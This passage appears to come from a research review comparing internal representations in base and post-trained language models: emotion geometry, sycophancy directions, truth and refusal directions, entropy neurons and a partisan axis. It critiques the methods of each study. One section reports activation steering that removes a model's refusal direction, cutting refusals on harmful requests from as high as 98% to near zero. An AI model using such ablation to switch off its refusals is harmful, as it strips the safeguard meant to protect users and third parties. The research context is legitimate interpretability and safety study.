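Keeman measured the silhouettes at each model's best probing layer, which differs between the base and post-trained versions. For texts that name emotions, the best layer in Llama-3-8B was layer 18 of 32 before post-training and layer 32 after it. In Gemma-2-9B it was layer 33 of 42 before and layer 22 after. If the silhouettes come from these layers, the later layer has the higher score in both models. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the best layers were 12 and 11, the scores hardly differ. Depth rather than training could therefore explain all three results. The choice of best layer is also somewhat arbitrary, because every model's best probe had an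 AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000.

Keeman labels this part of the study exploratory. In a further test of whether scenes about the same emotion resemble each other across topics, none of the 48 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With 12 scenes per emotion, the test had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting a real difference of the size usually observed.

Hollowell tested the same Gemma pair at a fixed layer, along with the 2- and 27-billion-parameter pairs. For each model, Hollowell calculated the cosine between every pair of its 171 emotion directions, then compared the base model's cosines with those of its post-trained version. Agreement was above 0.99 at every size. Resampling the stories within a single model gave an agreement of about 0.998 or higher, so the differences between versions are real but very small.

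This makes it less likely that post-training halved the clustering by emotion in Gemma-2-9B. But the two studies measure slightly different things. Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories for each emotion, which removes the scatter among individual texts, while the silhouette score includes it. Post-training could have increased the scatter without moving the averages.

Hollowell's comparison also can't detect whether post-training rotated all the emotion directions together. It supports the claim that post-training preserved the arrangement of emotions in Gemma, but it doesn't show that each emotion kept its direction.

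This arrangement of emotion concepts doesn't require assistant training. An earlier study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), took the method that Sofroniew and colleagues had used on Claude and applied it to the base model Gemma 2 27B. The main axis accounted for 26.7% of the variation among emotions in Gemma and about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. Claude wrote the stories for both studies, which may have made the results more alike.

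### The emotions that moved most

A few concepts can change even when the overall arrangement is stable. Hollowell aligned the two main axes of each base model with those of its post-trained version and measured how far each emotion moved. *Regretful*, *remorseful* and *guilty* were among the 13 that moved most at every size. At 27 billion parameters, *vindictive*, *vengeful* and *spiteful* moved even more. The group that includes *kind*, *grateful* and *loving* never moved most.

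These results concern the position of guilt among other emotions and don't establish a change in the concept of obligation. People often feel guilt after failing in a duty, but a model could place guilt differently while representing duties exactly as before. Hollowell tested a related idea, that post-training especially moves self-conscious moral emotions, and found no detectable effect. The analysis included only seven such emotions, so it could have missed a large effect.

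Activity changed less consistently across model sizes than position did. On neutral dialogues, post-training made *docile*, *resigned* and *patient* more active in Gemma 2 27B and *sympathetic* and *guilty* less active. This might suggest a more submissive assistant, but the changes had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those in the two smaller models and were at most weakly related to those in Claude. The ranking of emotions by how far they had moved was similar across sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 between the smallest and largest models. In this family, a concept's change in position was therefore a poor predictor of its change in activity.

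Keeman's experiments give a hint about effects on the output. Keeman switched off the attention or feed-forward part of one layer at a time and counted the parts whose loss cut accuracy on the scenes by more than 20%. In Llama-3.2-1B, there were 17 such parts out of 32 in the base model and 26 in the post-trained one. The count rose from 2 to 5 of 64 in Llama-3-8B and fell from 2 to 0 of 84 in Gemma-2-9B. So two versions of a model can identify an emotion almost equally well while depending on different parts of the network.

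### An early comparison in Llama 2

Comparisons of social concepts before and after post-training go back at least to 2023. The blog post *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* describes a quick experiment with sycophancy, agreeableness, power-seeking and other traits in Llama 2 7B. The experiment gave the base and chat versions multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, once with the answer that showed the trait and once with the other. Each version's direction for a trait was the difference between its average activations at the two kinds of answer.

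The base and chat directions had a cosine near 1 in the earliest layers. It then fell, but for some traits it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11 before the two directions diverged. The high early values are weak evidence of a shared concept, since early layers mostly reflect which words are in the text. The second peak is more interesting because it comes a third of the way through the network, where a model can already have combined the words into something more abstract.

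The cosine of 0.9 from the 2023 experiment and the 0.04 to 0.10 that Gupta and colleagues found for giving way in four newer families can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. In the 2023 experiment, both versions were given the same completed answers, so they only had to represent what a sycophantic choice looks like. Gupta and colleagues compared the state just before the assistant changed or kept its own answer, and joined all the layers into one vector. A model could easily keep its direction for what a sycophantic choice looks like while its direction for giving way changed.

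### Judging people by who they are

The evidence on how models judge people is mostly behavioural. *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, by Tak, Bolourani, Shank and Gratch, compared models with Affect Control Theory. This sociological theory predicts how people will judge someone from who that person is, what they do and whom they do it to. For example, a professor who praises a student should make a different impression from one who insults a student.

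*How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) is the first author's account of a study that tested models on nearly 26,000 artificial events. Most models judged people almost entirely by their identity, regardless of their actions. Post-training had inconsistent effects, making some models more extreme and moving others further from the theory's predictions. Tak mentions both base and fine-tuned models, but the study's abstract names only post-trained descendants of Llama 3 and GPT-4, so it is hard to say how much of the reliance on identity came from pretraining.

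Relying on identity is only loosely similar to deference, because a model can think well of professors in general without accepting a professor's answer to an exam question. Vijjini and colleagues found in a behavioural study of rank that the training stage made little difference to most effects, except that preference training slightly strengthened the link between speakers' rank and their use of pronouns.

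A model's behaviour may also be a poor guide to what it represents. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked models for their impression of a prompt's writer and got inconsistent answers. Probes recovered these impressions more consistently from the models' activations, and the impressions predicted the quality of the model's reply and how much it hedged. The probes measured warmth and competence, the two dimensions of a standard theory of stereotypes. These are close to the benevolence and ability that Mayer and colleagues list as grounds for trust, so the same probes could be a useful starting point for comparing trust in base and post-trained models.

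### Truth carries over and refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues ran the most complete set of transfer tests, covering factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. To locate knowledge, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one token and layer with the activation from the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that location carried information about the fact.

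The influential locations were the city, the country and the last token in both the base and the post-trained models. For Llama-3.1-8B, maps of these locations in the base model and in Meta's assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher. The correlations are partly a result of how the researchers drew the maps, because they set every location in the lower half of the range to zero. Individual locations could still differ by as much as half the scale.

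They then took the replacement activations from the other version of the model. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

The base model's truth direction also worked for steering the post-trained model. The effect was measured as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements, steering could raise it by at most 1.8, to 1. Raising it to 0.82 would be an effect of 0.9. On six subjects, the effect in the post-trained Llama was between 0.62 and 0.88 with its own direction and between 0.66 and 0.90 with the base model's. The two never differed by more than 0.04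 on the same subject. Results were similar for Mistral-7B.

Truth is the clearest case of a concept that survived post-training with much the same effect, because the truth direction from the base model steers the post-trained model as effectively as the post-trained model's own direction does. However, the test prompts gave four worked examples and then asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". The result doesn't show that the model relies on this direction in ordinary conversation, where a user may not want to hear that a statement is false.

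The Llama results on refusal left open whether the base model's direction failed because the researchers had taken it from a different token position. They also tested two other model families, using the same layer and position for the base and post-trained versions.

| Post-trained model | Test | Refused without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
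| Gemma-2-9B | Added on harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Removed on harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Added on harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Removed on harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In Gemma, the base model's direction again had little effect, so the choice of position doesn't explain the failure. Du and colleagues interpret the Qwen results the same way, but removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as removing the assistant's own direction did. The small Qwen assistant seems to depend on something close to the direction its base model already had. Whether post-training replaces the refusal direction therefore depends on the model, much as its effects on moral foundations did.

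The SFT model in the Llama results comes from the Tülu 3 project. It and Meta's assistant were trained separately from the same base model, so the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the assistant. A difference between the two could come from differences in the developers' data as easily as from the training that follows SFT.

### The same neurons with different confidence

Post-trained models are often more confident than their base models, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in *entropy neurons*. These last-layer neurons change how spread out the model's probabilities are without changing which token ranks first. The researchers picked ten in each model by their weights. Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's assistant shared eight, and the other pairs shared eight to ten.

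They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. The overlap shows that post-training left the neurons' weights almost unchanged, but the researchers didn't compare the neurons' activity. The same neurons could be much more active in the assistant, which would sharpen its probabilities. Recording their activity in both versions would test this. For the four social concepts, the equivalent would be a change in how the model uses a concept without a change in the concept itself.

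Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models more confident, increasing the margin by which they favored their own answers several times over. This larger margin hides the effect of a professor's suggestion. If a few neurons control the margin, researchers could reduce it in the post-trained model to the base model's level and test whether the two models then defer equally.

### A partisan axis before and after post-training

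Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that RLHF leaves Llama 3.1 8B's representation of partisanship intact but disconnects it from what the model writes. This is the strongest claim that post-training separates a concept from the output. Partisanship is related to loyalty, although recognising a Republican text is different from siding with Republicans.

Tam used an axis from earlier work on the post-trained model, in which a probe on layer 18 had learned to distinguish tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democratic members. The dataset contained 190,491 tweets, and the probe's AUROC was 0.935. Positive scores mean Republican and negative scores mean Democratic. Tam gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is", and projected the resulting activations onto the axis.

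| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest score | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Dictionary features used across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The range was less than a quarter as wide after post-training. The replies changed too. The base model continued the sentence about abortion with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides.

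One prompt accounts for much of the base model's range, and so for much of the fourfold narrowing after post-training. "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank, scored 1.25 in the base model. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the post-trained model's.

It is less clear that the narrower scores mean less partisanship. In the post-trained model, the average Republican tweet scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet −0.086. The model's scores on the 84 prompts spanned more than twice the distance between these averages, yet all its replies were neutral. Tam attributes most of the model's average score of 0.169 to a constant inherited from the tweets, and most of the rest to a feature for formal text with numbered lists, so the axis evidently measures style as well as politics.

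The base model's scores are even harder to interpret, because the axis comes from the other model. Tam acknowledges this and says the scores shouldn't be read as partisan. But without them, the comparison doesn't show that the base model had a partisan direction for post-training to preserve. The base model's partisan replies suggest that it had one, but not that this direction lay along the same axis.

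### What does a silent feature mean?

Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets' activations at layer 18, and used the tweets that most activated each feature to identify five with recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on President Biden, and another to progressive advocacy. In the post-trained model, all five features were exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

The contrast with the base model is smaller than this sounds. Tam describes the five features as only sporadically active in the base model and lists seven cases, out of 420 combinations of feature and prompt. In three of the seven, the feature Tam had labelled as social justice advocacy was active on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, so its label may be too narrow.

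A zero also depends partly on the method. For each text, this autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest of its 32,768 features and sets the rest to zero, so a political feature ranked 65th would appear completely inactive. In the post-trained model, features for formal style could have pushed political features out of the top 64 without removing any political information from the activation.

The autoencoder's dictionary may also fit one version better than the other. Tam learned the axis in the post-trained model, and if the autoencoder also comes from that model, it would describe the base model's activations less accurately. The base model's use of 706 features could then reflect a poor fit rather than a richer set of ideas. Comparing the overall reconstruction error in both versions would test this.

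The prompts may not have been equivalent either. The post-trained model often began a new sentence instead of continuing the one it was given, which suggests that it received the text as a user's message in a chat template. If so, and if Tam measured the last token, that token would have been the same template marker for every prompt. This alone could make the scores more alike and reduce the number of active features.

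### Did post-training cut the path to the output?

Steering is the main evidence for the claim that RLHF cut the path from political features to the model's output. Tam added the directions of two political features, three style features and the full partisan axis to layer 18 while the models continued 12 of the prompts. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally.

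Tam reports that the partisan scores shifted by exactly the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the post-trained model's representation still responds. But this result is guaranteed by arithmetic. If h is the activation, w the axis, d the feature's direction and α the strength, then

(h + αd) · w = h · w + α(d · w)

The shift α(d · w) doesn't depend on h, so it would be the same in any model, including one with no concept of partisanship.

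The generated text provides limited evidence. Tam generated 360 continuations from each model but compares them using examples rather than a score for partisanship. In two of the examples where the base model supposedly followed the steering, it took much the same position without steering. Before Tam added the progressive feature, the model had already called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and defended diversity programmes. The anti-Biden example is more convincing because the model changed sides.

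The earlier study also gives direct evidence that the path still exists, because strengthening the whole axis made the post-trained model reverse its stance on some prompts. At the highest strength in the new study, the full axis moves the partisan score by 12, while the political features move it by less than 1.5. Changing the post-trained model's reply may take a larger push than a single feature provides. The model's activation vectors may also be longer than the base model's, or it might be very likely to open with a neutral sentence. In that case, steering could make a partisan reply much more probable but still not the most probable one.

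The results therefore fit a weakened path better than a severed one. They also don't show that RLHF was responsible, because the comparison between the base model and the finished assistant spans every stage of post-training. An assistant could learn to list arguments on both sides from SFT alone, by imitating balanced replies.

### Probing and steering both versions

Training a probe on the base model's own activations for the same tweets would show whether party can be decoded from them before post-training. If it can, the cosine between the base and post-trained party axes would measure how far the axis rotated. The test should give both models the tweets as plain text, then give them to the post-trained model again inside its chat template.

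For steering, each version would receive its own axis and the other version's, with the push scaled to the length of its activations. Instead of reading samples, the researcher could write a Republican and a Democratic continuation of every prompt and calculate

log p(Republican continuation) − log p(Democratic continuation)

with and without steering. This would register a change even if the model never wrote either continuation, so a strong habit of opening neutrally wouldn't hide it. Several strengths would show whether the post-trained model fails to respond or only needs a larger push.

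If the two axes were nearly parallel and both affected the base model's output, but neither had much effect after post-training, then post-training would have weakened the concept's effect on output while leaving the concept in place. If each version of the model responded strongly to its own axis and weakly to the other's, post-training would have changed the concept's direction. If the base model's axis had little effect even in the base model, the concept might never have had a strong effect on output.
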